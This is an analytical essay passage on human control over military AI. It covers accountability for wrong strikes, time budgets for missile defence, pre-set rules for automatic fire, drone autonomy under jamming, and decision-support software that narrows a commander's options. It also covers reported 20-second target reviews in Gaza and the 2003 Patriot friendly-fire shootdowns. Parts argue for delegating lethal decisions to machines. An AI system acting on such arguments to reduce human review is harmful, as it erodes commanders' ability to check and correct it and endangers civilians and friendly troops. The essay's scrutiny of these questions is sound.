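None of these texts gives the workshop's answer that the commander always has the last word. They also focus on what the person knows about the machine, but an officer may understand perfectly how a target-ranking program works and still not know that one of its records is three years old. The US requirement for auditable data sources comes closest to addressing this problem, but it applies to weapons, and an auditable record does not help an officer who has to decide before anyone has audited it.

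The UN talks, too, are about autonomous weapons, so even if they succeed, they would leave most decision support to national rules. A group of government experts, which works by consensus, had until the end of 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. In September 2025, 42 states told the group in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft, according to The Cove. Any text the experts agree on would bind a state only after that state accepted it in a further legal instrument.

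Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, a critical gap exposed by the push to put AI into weapons. Two governments could both promise to keep such weapons under control but mean different weapons.

### Who answers for a wrong decision

All these rules assume that a person will answer for a mistake, and many people think this is the best reason to keep the final decision human. If an attack kills the wrong people, investigators cannot punish software, and they cannot fairly punish a person who had no power to prevent it. Those who hold this view therefore argue that someone who could have decided otherwise must make the decision.

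Military law places responsibility on people. As Lyngaas explains, commanders must minimise civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use. In its strict legal sense, command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Software cannot commit a crime, so when it makes a mistake, investigators have to examine the commander's own decision to rely on it. Most of this law protects civilians. When an attack kills friendly troops, commanders usually answer to their own army's rules and courts.

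In a hypothetical case, an officer has two minutes to decide on a proposed target marked as an ammunition store. The screen shows coordinates, a picture and a high score, but not when anyone last confirmed what the building is for, and nobody on duty can tell her. She can press "reject", so formally she has a choice. But any reason she has to reject this target applies equally to the fifty before it. If she rejects all of them, her unit stops fighting, and her superiors will probably replace her with someone who approves them.

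Gary Corn, a former senior legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system that was part of it. If the officer's reliance was reasonable, she is not to blame, and having a human make the final decision has not given investigators anyone who is. If it was unreasonable, they have to say what she should have done with two minutes and no way to check, because her signature identifies her without establishing that she is the right person to blame.

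Lack of time makes the problem worse. General Michael Kurilla, who oversaw the US bombing of Iran in 2025, said that his command had built a system able to attack over a thousand targets every 24 hours. A thousand a day is one every 86 seconds. If a hypothetical team of ten officers on duty shared the work equally, each would have about 14 minutes per target, which may be enough to read a file but is seldom enough to send a drone to look at a building. Several people may review each attack, but whoever sets the number of targets and reviewers also determines how much checking anyone can do.

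A senior commander could have ordered fewer attacks, assigned more staff, or refused software that hides the age of its records. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". The chain of command matters here because an investigation that stops at the operator will miss the people who left her without the means to check.

When a dozen people share responsibility, often none of them is held responsible. The directive partly addresses this problem for weapons by specifying which officials must approve an autonomous system and requiring the armed services to certify that operators are trained to use it. An army could do the same for decision support by making one named officer responsible for the accuracy of the target records and another for the pace of approvals. Otherwise, the officer at the screen is the easiest person to blame.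 *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

The accountability argument also permits more delegation than its supporters tend to admit. The airfield commander who let her battery fire automatically for two hours could have refused, or set a shorter time or a smaller area. If she knew how the battery behaves and which friendly aircraft were due, she can answer for a wrong shot at least as well as the officer with two minutes and a picture. Delegation makes it hard to hold anyone responsible when the machine does something that nobody who approved it could reasonably have expected, so the directive's rules on testing and training matter more to accountability than having a person press an approval button.

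A supporter of the human final decision could reply that a commander cannot foresee everything. If a friendly jet comes home from the north with a broken transponder, a person at the console might recognise it when the battery would not. That is a good reason to want a person there, but it concerns who makes fewer mistakes, not who is to blame. An army can know exactly whom to blame for a friendly-fire death and still have done nothing to prevent it. The threat of blame makes commanders more careful only if there is something they can check.

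## The case for letting machines take some final decisions

People who favour delegation make four arguments. Some missiles arrive before anyone can approve a shot. A mass attack can give an operator more targets than he or she can handle. A drone can't receive permission to fire if the enemy has jammed its radio link. And tired or frightened people also kill by mistake.

Deveraux's *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, gives the fullest recent version of this case. He wants the Pentagon to focus less on what an operator can do after a weapon is activated, and to specify what a commander must do before activating it.

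### How many seconds a crew has

Suppose that a ship's radar first detects a missile 25 km away. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship in about 83 seconds. At 1,000 metres a second, it needs 25. The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. The radar and software have to form a track and identify it, and the ship's own missile, the interceptor, has to fly out and destroy the attacker at a safe distance. The time left for a person is:

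$$t = \frac{D-d}{v} - \frac{d}{u} - s$$

Here $D$ is the distance at which the radar detects the missile, $d$ is the shortest distance at which the ship can safely destroy it, $v$ is the missile's speed, $u$ is the interceptor's average speed, and $s$ is the time needed for tracking and identification. The first term is the time the missile takes to reach distance $d$. The interceptor must get there by then, so the formula subtracts its flight time as well as $s$.

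Aegis, the combat system on many US warships, compresses the whole process from detection to engagement "into seconds", according to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the US Navy's ships. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* mentions engagement windows of "mere seconds". Both phrases are too vague to calculate with, so the table uses assumed values of 4 km for the last safe distance, 1,000 metres a second for the interceptor's average speed, and 10 seconds for tracking and identification.

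| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detection to impact | 83 s | 25 s |
| Last 4 km of the missile's flight | −13 s | −4 s |
| Interceptor's flight to 4 km | −4 s | −4 s |
| Tracking and identification | −10 s | −10 s |
| **Left for a person** | **56 s** | **7 s** |

An officer who needs ten seconds to look at the screen and approve the shot has plenty of time against the slower missile, but approves three seconds too late against the faster one. A second shot at the faster missile is also impossible. If the crew needs five seconds to see that the first interceptor has missed and to fire another, the first would have had to leave the ship one second before the radar detected the missile.

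These results depend heavily on the radar detecting the missile at 25 km. CIMSEC, a forum on maritime security, notes that temperature, humidity, wind and the state of the sea strongly affect how radar energy travels. If the radar detects the missile only at 15 km, the officer has 23 seconds for the slower missile, and even an automatic system would fire at the faster one three seconds too late. Delegation therefore helps only when there is enough time for an automatic system to fire but not enough for the crew to approve the shot.

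### When the targets outnumber the crew

A mass attack makes this problem more common. If ten of the slower missiles arrive together and one officer considers them in turn, she has less than six seconds for each. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) lists the radar's capacity as more than 100 targets, far more than she can judge in the time available. She could approve the whole group at once, but if the software had wrongly included a friendly jet, she would be approving fire on that too.

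Long watches make people even less reliable. Deveraux notes that machines stay alert more steadily in monotonous work, and that both target-recognition software and people are imperfect. He also cites the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who expect that giving AI some battlefield command functions will help prevent friendly fire. It is fair to compare the machine with a real, tired officer, but that comparison alone does not show which makes fewer mistakes, and Patriot batteries running largely automatically shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

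Ukraine's experience suggests that an army can sometimes defend against large drone attacks without delegating final decisions to machines. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, describes a Russian attack with 999 drones on 24 March 2026, the largest of the war. Ukraine intercepted more than 90 per cent of drones that month. Much of its defence relies on cheap interceptor drones that people fly by remote control, and one Ukrainian brigade credits such drones with a third of all Russian air targets destroyed over the country. One interviewee said that manufacturers are working on fully autonomous interceptors but "are not there yet".

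The comparison with a ship is imperfect because these attack drones are slow and many crews across a large country share the work of stopping them, while a ship under attack may have only its own crew. Even if crews stopped 90 per cent, about 100 of 999 drones would get through. Molloy recommends that Australia prepare legal rules for automatic defence against swarms, because there may be no time to approve each shot. But she wants people to first authorise the mission limits, the rules for opening fire and the types of target.

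### A decision taken in advance

Air-defence crews already let machines take some final decisions. The US Navy's specification for ship manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, refers to a function through which the crew enters "doctrine", a set of rules inside the combat system, by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions". Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that the commander of an Aegis ship chooses a set of rules for the expected threat. The system then acts within those rules, and the commander does not approve every intercept.

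Patriot batteries on land also have automatic modes. Deveraux writes that in certain modes of such defensive systems, the operator is only on the loop. Usually no target appears, and the crew eventually switches the system back or turns it off.

In a hypothetical case, a ship's captain allows automatic fire for the next 40 minutes. The system may engage only objects within 25 km that fly towards the ship from the north-east at more than 280 metres a second and give no valid IFF reply. The range limit protects aircraft passing at a distance, and the direction limit protects friendly jets returning to a base in the south. The minimum speed protects airliners, which cruise at about 250 metres a second, but it also prevents the system from firing at a missile flying at 240, which the crew would have to engage manually.

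The time limit matters because the captain knows which friendly aircraft should be flying now but not which will be flying tomorrow. Suppose that friendly aircraft stray into the zone unannounced and at random, on average $\lambda$ times an hour. The chance that at least one does so within $T$ hours is:

$$1-e^{-\lambda T}$$

If the event happens once every 50 hours on average, $\lambda$ is 0.02 per hour, and the chance of it happening at least once is about 4 per cent over two hours and 38 per cent over a full day. A larger zone also raises the chance, because it increases $\lambda$.

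The Pentagon faced this problem with the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small flying weapon that searched an area for ground targets. Developers tested it successfully, but it never entered service. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense whom Deveraux quotes, says leaders considered the risk of unintended engagements too high, especially over larger areas and longer missions.

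Advocates say that when a weapon fires automatically within such limits, it is carrying out a decision a human made earlier. Deveraux argues that people are always in control of these weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. He wants certified operators, clear rules on which commanders may authorise a launch, limits for each mission, and an investigation when something goes wrong.

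Taken literally, the claim that people are always in control is too broad, because it applies even to a landmine, which has a designer and a soldier who chose where to lay it. Deveraux himself uses mines as a precedent. He asks the Pentagon to define the loop so broadly that no weapon could fall outside human control, but that definition would not distinguish careful delegation from careless delegation. The captain in the example decided about a class of objects, and the machine decides whether a particular object belongs to that class. How well her decision protects a friendly pilot depends on what she knew about who would enter the zone.

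The US Navy has a similar arrangement between people, called command by negation, in which a subordinate acts unless a superior objects. But a subordinate may hesitate if they see something the superior did not foresee, whereas an automatic mode will fire at anything that meets its conditions.

### Drones that lose contact

In his article for the Lieber Institute, Carey argues that approving every attack requires a radio link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Near the front, jamming routinely cuts the link between drone and pilot. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms* reports a warning that the share of drones hitting their targets keeps falling.

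Both sides have responded with terminal guidance, software that steers the drone over the last part of its flight. The pilot flies the drone by camera and locks onto the target in the image. The software then tracks the target and keeps steering if the signal fails. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a Russian model, the Tyuvik, that attacks by itself after an operator has chosen the target. Russian forces intercepted video of a Ukrainian drone that kept its lock and flew on after losing its signal, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*.

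In these cases a person has already taken the final decision, so terminal guidance is not delegation. Jamming is an argument for delegation only when the drone has to find a target after losing contact. Some long-range drones come closer to doing that. A Ukrainian government account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) describes drones that navigate without GPS by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite images. They fly the final approach autonomously while software searches the live video for military equipment. Planners still make the final decision if they chose a particular fuel depot before launch, but they delegate it if the drone may attack any vehicle that resembles a tank.

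Reports differ on how well terminal guidance works. The website Trench Art says the technology has largely solved the jamming problem, and dates its large-scale use to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range ones. Molloy, whose research runs to mid-2026, calls drones with terminal guidance "immature and unreliable at scale". Both may be right, since an army can sensibly use an unreliable drone in large numbers if the drone is cheap and jamming would otherwise make it miss.

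Practitioners have more doubts about drones that choose their own targets. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* draws on more than a dozen interviews with developers, drone makers, military insiders and analysts. It concludes that no single weapon yet navigates, detects, selects and attacks without a pilot, although each of these abilities exists separately. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard said nobody had cleanly solved reliability and identification. An officer in the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's separate drone service, reported that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see. He considered progress just a matter of time, but said the current models were not good.

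Merlin Hipp, who founded a German company that works with Ukraine, was more optimistic. He said his firm's software could identify Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty, and he expected the next version to match the best pilots. The percentages he showed on screen appear to be the software's confidence scores for its labels, which can differ from how often the labels are right.

The officer complained about missed targets, which mostly waste drones, but false identifications are worse for friendly troops. If a developer lowers the score a drone needs to attack, it will miss fewer enemy tanks but attack more vehicles it shouldn't. Ukraine and Russia both use Soviet-designed tanks, so software that recognises the model perfectly may still not identify which side the tank belongs to. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*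 describes full autonomy as an aspiration and human oversight as critical in decisions to attack.

Both sides also avoid jamming by flying drones that a pilot controls through a trailing fibre-optic cable. Molloy puts their typical range in January 2026 at 15 to 25 km and cites later reports of 40 to 50 km. The cable adds weight and can catch on trees, but as long as it stays intact, the pilot can still call off the attack.

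### Where the advocates stop

Carey would divide the battlefield into cells on a map, each with a limit on what a drone may do there and for how long. In a cell with no civilians and no friendly troops, a drone certified for a certain class of target could attack on its own for a set period. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could do so; with any other drone, a person would have to decide. The crew loads the map before launch, and the drone follows it using an onboard clock and sensors that estimate its position from its movements. When the period ends, the drone returns to its most restrictive mode.

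Carey accepts that software may draft these maps, but wants people to approve the cells and choose what the drones may attack. He concedes that keeping the cells correct as the battle moves "is the real work". His plan is weakest here, because the jamming that cuts a drone off from its pilot also blocks any warning that a friendly platoon has entered the cell. The platoon's main protection is then the time limit, so a commander should open a cell only for as long as they can predict where friendly troops will be.

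Deveraux expects the first such weapons to stay far from friendly forces and civilians. He suggests the Pentagon could forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. But he accepts less certainty about targets when the enemy is overwhelming a position, and would let the operator of a protective drone swarm stop supervising it when the unit is in danger of being overrun. Friendly and enemy troops are likely to be closest together at such moments, so these exceptions would remove protection from friendly fire when troops need it most.

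*The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that an army whose people approve every step may lose to one that lets its machines act without approval. Its main example is cyber defence, where the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack using it fell from a year around 2021 to less than a day in 2026. Mistakes in cyber defence usually damage networks rather than kill people. The article would keep people in charge of planning, intelligence analysis and logistics, and it admits that most autonomous military systems still lack the test evidence needed to justify trusting them.

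### From missiles to plans and targets

Some writers extend the argument about speed to command itself. Nalin and Tripodi (2023), in *Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process*, expect people to struggle to decide in time when fighting spans land, sea, air, space and computer networks at once. They see great benefit in letting machines decide without a human in the loop in such conditions. They also report an objection by Anupam Tiwari and Adarsh Tiwari, who point out that moving troops and munitions often takes up most of the response time. If a reserve needs three hours to reach the front, waiting two minutes for the commander's approval lengthens the response by about 1 per cent.

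Nalin and Tripodi reply that a headquarters has to keep adjusting its orders after the troops have moved, so the delay recurs with each adjustment. But troops can usually keep moving while the commander considers the next change. The reply is a good reason to have software monitor the battle and recommend changes, but a much weaker reason to let it issue the orders.

Attackers can choose when to strike most targets on the ground. A crew must respond to an incoming missile before it hits, but a warehouse will probably still be there tomorrow. War on the Rocks warns in an article on AI and targeting that a thousand strikes a day leave too little time to review each one, but the headquarters sets that pace and can slow down. Mobile rocket launchers and air-defence radars are harder cases because they may move or stop transmitting before anyone approves an attack.

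Targets are usually harder to identify on the ground as well. A missile can be partly identified by its high speed towards the ship, and an air-defence radar by its signal, but other targets give fewer clues. Deveraux suggests that a weapon could find enemy command posts by looking for tents with heavy radio emissions, but a field hospital or a friendly headquarters might also fit that description. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation regards this spread of AI beyond the older, bounded systems as the most urgent problem. The group acknowledges many advantages of autonomous attacks but wants a legal minimum of human involvement. A July House bill described in Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), however, would accept "human oversight" as an alternative to approval.

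Even when time is short and identity is certain, the decision may not suit a machine. In an example from War on the Rocks, forces have found an enemy commander who is about to leave for an unknown place. An attack would be lawful, but it would almost certainly end the secret ceasefire talks he is involved in. A ship's captain can specify in advance which approaching objects to shoot down, because she knows roughly what a missile will look like. But someone could have specified in advance whether to attack this commander only by foreseeing the talks and deciding how much they mattered.

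## The case that a human final say is not enough

Supporters of delegation complain that a human final say can take too long. Other critics want people to keep the final decision but doubt that approving a machine's recommendation is enough to keep it. If they are right, an army could follow the Istanbul workshop's advice, use AI only as a supporting tool, and still let software make most of the important choices before the commander sees the recommendation.

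Witnesses raised this problem at the congressional hearing of 16 September 2026 that Oliverio reported on. They included Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa, a research fellow in applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentions concern about "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". Months earlier, a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, had raised doubts about the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting.

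### How software shapes a choice before anyone makes it

An essay published by E-International Relations (2022) argues that "decisions are process outputs", not the single moments of choice people often picture. It compares them to cooking, where using chilli powder instead of nutmeg changes the dinner before anyone eats it. Similarly, a person with the final say can reject an AI's recommendation but can't assess options they were never shown.

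Software in a headquarters can influence a commander's decision by selecting which reports the staff reads, ranking the options and setting the pace. Suppose a planning system generates 30 courses of action for an attack across a river and shows the commander the three it ranks highest. If the commander picks one, the software has discarded 27 plans and the commander two. That count exaggerates the software's influence if the 27 were hopeless, as many machine-made plans may be. The software's selection matters if they included a plan the commander would have preferred.

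Suppose also that the system scores each plan out of ten for speed, low casualties and how much of the reserve it leaves free. The table shows four of the 30 plans under two sets of weights. The other 26 score lower under both.

| Plan | Speed | Low casualties | Free reserve | Total with weights of 50, 40 and 10% | Total with weights of 40, 40 and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern crossing at dawn | 9 | 6 | 2 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
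| Northern crossing at night | 8 | 7 | 2 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Northern crossing after shelling | 8 | 6 | 3 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Southern road | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6.2 | 6.6 |

With the first set of weights, the commander sees three versions of the same crossing. The southern road ranks fourth, so she never sees it. Moving ten percentage points of weight from speed to the reserve would put it first. Whoever set the weights, perhaps a contractor's programmer a year earlier, has therefore decided where the brigade will attack, leaving the commander to choose the hour. She can reject all three plans, but has no obvious reason to, because each looks sound on the measures she can see.

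War on the Rocks uses the term "triage trap" for a situation in which software determines which options a commander sees. The same thing happens with target lists. If a system ranks 200 possible targets and the force can attack only 20 that day, nobody consciously decides to leave the other 180 alone. The ranking largely determines which targets are attacked, even if an officer carefully reviews the top 20.

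In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which the International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned, Arthur Holland Michel describes how one program can also merge steps that people used to take separately. An analyst might once have identified a vehicle, one officer checked for civilians nearby, and another chosen the weapon. Any of them could have stopped the attack. When one system does all of this and produces a single proposal, the person at the end can only approve or reject it, and may have no better basis for that choice than general trust in the system.

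Merging the steps also lets one error affect all of them. If a mapping tool puts a clinic in the wrong place, the planning tool may choose too large a bomb and the damage estimate will be too low. The officer then sees a target, a weapon and an estimate that are consistent with one another, which makes the proposal look more reliable than it is.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, says the Pentagon used many AI decision support systems to plan strikes in the war with Iran. He reads the proposals in Congress as a demand for some kind of governance over these systems as well as over weapons.

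The effect of faster planning is harder to see on a screen than a missing option. Holland Michel cites a 2003 experiment in which a tool for developing courses of action cut a planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes. Headquarters staff could use the time saved to question the plan. They could also issue the order at once and start on the next one, which is tempting when their superiors bought the software for speed. They would then lose the hours in which they would have argued about the terrain and learned the plan well enough to notice when it stopped working.

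The critics disagree on how to describe a human's approval of a machine's proposal. Holland Michel insists that software doesn't make decisions, and that a person who does exactly what it proposes has still decided. Woodcock (2023), in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, reports that Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, told a panel in The Hague that it becomes impossible to separate the machine's influence from the human's. She also thinks the phrase "meaningful human control" is misleading, because it implies that the person judges independently and that control is either present or absent.

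Holland Michel is formally right that the commander at the river makes the final decision, since nobody else has a say after her. But Klonowska's point explains why an observer learns so little from that. How much the commander decided depends on what the software left open and on whether she could realistically have answered differently. If she could not, her approval satisfies a rule that requires a human in the loop but does not affect the outcome.

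### Reports of very short reviews in Gaza

The best-known accounts of humans approving targets in name only come from the early part of Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, Bethan McKernan and Harry Davies reported in The Guardian, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, that Israel had used AI to identify 37,000 Hamas targets. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day. The ICRC report cites the same article for the claim that officials lowered the software's threshold for identifying someone as a member of an armed group in the war's first weeks.

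The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

These accounts conflict on what the software did, but they could both be true about the length of the reviews, because a rule that requires an independent examination doesn't show how long analysts spent on one. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) says the organisation has since documented Israel's use of automated digital tools in Gaza, some of which use AI. That supports the claim that such tools exist, but it doesn't show how carefully people checked their output. The 20-second figure comes from an anonymous officer's testimony about one stage of the war and is not a measured average.

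The reported change of threshold deserves as much attention as the 20 seconds, because it shows how a technical setting can weaken a review without any change to the written procedure. Suppose an officer reviews names for eight hours a day. If the software produces 100 names a day, the officer has nearly five minutes for each. If a lower threshold raises the number to 400, the officer has 72 seconds. The added names are also the ones the software was least sure about, so the list needs more checking when there is less time for it.

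### Human staffs filter too

Commanders have never seen everything their headquarters knows. A staff chooses which reports to pass on and drops most ideas for a plan before anyone writes them down. If the staff favours one plan, it can present it beside two weak ones. Staffs also draw up the tables of expected battle decisions, which the E-International Relations essay notes some scholars find inflexible. If shaping the options takes a decision away from the commander, staff officers have been doing that for generations. Gregor Pavlin, an engineer at the defence company Thales, reminded the panel in The Hague that people have biases too.

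Software can make the filtering easier to inspect than it is with a human staff, since few staffs could tell a commander which plans they discarded early in a meeting. The river-crossing system could store all thirty plans with their scores and weights, so the commander could ask for the whole list, change one weight and see the southern road move to the top.

This is a good reply to anyone who objects to filtering itself, because a commander without a filter would get more reports than they could read. It is a weaker reply to the worry about how mistakes spread. Suppose that ten brigades each have a human staff with a one in ten chance of missing the same threat. If the staffs work independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If all ten brigades rely on one program with the same error rate, the chance that they all miss it is one in ten. In both cases, one brigade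 misses the threat on average. But with separate staffs, other brigades will almost certainly see it and can warn their neighbour.

Real staffs are not fully independent of one another, because their officers attended the same schools and read the same intelligence. An army could also run several different programs to make shared errors less likely. But armies buy shared software partly so that every headquarters works from the same picture of the situation, and an error in that picture can mislead all of them at once.

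A human staff works slowly, which limits how many poorly checked proposals can reach a commander in a day. Software removes that limit, but the commander has no more time to review the proposals.

The comparison also fails when the commander asks why. A major who ruled out the southern road can explain that he drove it last week and the bridge was damaged, and the commander can tell from his answer whether he thought it through. She can't question a large neural network this way, because even a fluent explanation may not describe how the network reached its answer.

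A log of an AI system's recommendations is of limited use in explaining a mistake. The ICRC report notes that a rule-based tool always gives the same output for the same input, while a machine-learning system may not. Investigators who rerun such a system may therefore get a different recommendation, unless its developers saved the exact version and settings. War on the Rocks contrasts this with the review of a mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. An army can correct a false assumption once it has found one, but if nobody can follow how the software chose a target, the army may know only that the choice was wrong.

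### Time, information and authority to refuse

The critics want the person who decides to have enough time to think, enough information to question the recommendation, and real authority to refuse it. The ICRC asks for all three in slightly different words.

Time is the easiest to measure. Neil Davison, a policy adviser at the ICRC, asked the panel in The Hague whether the law of armed conflict sets a speed limit, given that it requires human judgment. No treaty specifies how many minutes a review must take, but a headquarters could choose a figure and calculate how many targets its officers can review. If each review takes 30 minutes, ten officers on duty around the clock can review 480 targets a day, less than half the number General Kurilla's system could attack. The ICRC adds that armies already recognise that slowing down, which they call "tactical patience", can reduce civilian casualties.

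A ship's crew with seven seconds to stop a missile doesn't have time to consider whether to approve the shot. By the critics' own reasoning, approval is then close to a formality, and the navy would do better to call it delegation and focus on the limits the captain sets beforehand. Their argument therefore doesn't always favour more approvals. When nobody has time to consider an approval, a commander can respond by slowing down or by admitting that the machine decides.

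A person reviewing an AI system's recommendation needs more information than a picture and a score. The ICRC wants users to be able to check an output against another source. A photograph from the database that produced the recommendation is a poor check because it may contain the same error. Users also need context. Holland Michel cites a study of automatic target recognition software, which found that the software tended to increase operators' workload in three field exercises and in Bosnia. The operators no longer had the surrounding details and the memory of earlier events that they normally relied on.

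But more information takes longer to read, so meeting this condition makes the first harder to meet. Jurriaan van Diggelen, who studies how soldiers work with machines, suggested that a system show several possible actions, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, and keep its explanations short. He would have software estimate safety and the chance of success, and let the commander decide how much danger to accept for the mission. In the river example, the system would show the southern road, even though it ranked fourth, because it differs from the other plans.

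An officer's authority to refuse a target exists only on paper unless the army accepts "I don't know enough about this target" as a sufficient reason and doesn't replace officers who give it often. The number of refusals doesn't show whether officers have this authority, because a reviewer who approves 500 targets in a row may have excellent software or may have stopped checking. Even officers who are free to refuse may not do so, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias.

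A War on the Rocks article argues that Western armies probably cannot keep their current form of oversight and also use AI at full speed. It proposes redesigning oversight with more AI, including a second system that challenges every targeting recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. Such a system could raise objections that a tired reviewer would not think of. But if both systems use the same database, the second will probably accept the same outdated entry as the first, and someone still needs time to weigh its objections. The article acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved, and that its plan would almost certainly require more trust in the technology than governments are comfortable with.

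Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies and states to stop providing AI systems for the military "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. Its signatories object to the speed and scale of the attacks that AI makes possible. Better human review would answer only part of that objection, since an army with enough reviewers could spend half an hour on each target and still attack a thousand a day. Klonowska made a similar point in The Hague, arguing that even where each use of these systems complies with the law, governments should consider how they affect the overall level of violence.

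## Whether machines or people cause more losses among friendly forces

The Istanbul workshop warned that leaving the final decision to AI could kill friendly troops, but cited no case of this happening. Investigations of friendly fire allow a partial test of this warning. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft that their software had misclassified as missiles. In 2024, the captain of a US cruiser fired on two American jets, and in 2026 a Kuwaiti pilot reportedly shot down three more.

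These cases support the warning less clearly than one might expect. In the Patriot case with the fullest public account, a human crew made the final decision and got it wrong because they trusted the label on their screen.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot batteries to shoot down ballistic missiles. The batteries were not generally assigned to defend against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which can home in on a battery's radar signal.

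On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the battery's crew saw a symbol for one coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. They fired and killed both airmen.

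The crew had followed their rules. The US investigators concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense", and found no negligence (DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)). The British board listed eight contributory factors, most of which arose before the Tornado appeared on the radar:

- Engineers had based the software's criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so the criteria were very broad. The board thought they should have reflected what Iraq actually had.
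- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no wider picture of the aircraft around them.
- Nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, that gave no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for returning without IFF, but the airmen did not know they needed it.

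The missing codes may have mattered less than the fault, because a transponder without power cannot answer any query. A better link to headquarters would probably have helped more than the codes. The board thought a crew with more information would likely have recognised that the aircraft was friendly and its IFF was broken.

The British summary describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was largely cut off from its headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself. The software classified the aircraft and the crew launched the missile, so there was a human in the loop.

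The second case is less clear. On 2 April 2003, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The main official source is a public summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense. Its wording implies that the software had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. The summary doesn't give the time available or the battery's operating mode, and the full report is secret. The AI Incident Database, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists the case under a title that describes the pilot as killed "Upon Approval to Fire". This wording suggests that a person approved the shot, but it is weak evidence because it appears only in a title.

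The Board reports that Patriot batteries in that war generally followed a "largely automatic" operating protocol, and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes the Army's briefing on the shootdowns, according to which twelve years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to track everything else in the air.

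The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. SpaceNews took this to mean that the Army had given Patriot too much autonomy. The Istanbul workshop gave similar advice in 2015. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had the power to hold fire. They lacked a reason to doubt the symbol on their display, and adding another confirmation step would not have given them one.

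Waiting might have saved the Tornado. The British board thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Patriot crew would have seen the same symbol for a real anti-radiation missile, and in that case waiting could have killed them.

Patriot's software applied rules in which engineers had specified the flight paths and other features that counted as a hostile missile. Most current image-recognition software instead learns from examples. Because Patriot's rules were written down, the British board could identify the criteria the Tornado had met and say how to tighten them. The shootdowns are weak evidence of how often a modern learned system would misclassify an aircraft. They are better evidence of how people respond to a confident label when they have a minute to decide and no other source of information, a problem that does not depend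 on how the software produced the label.

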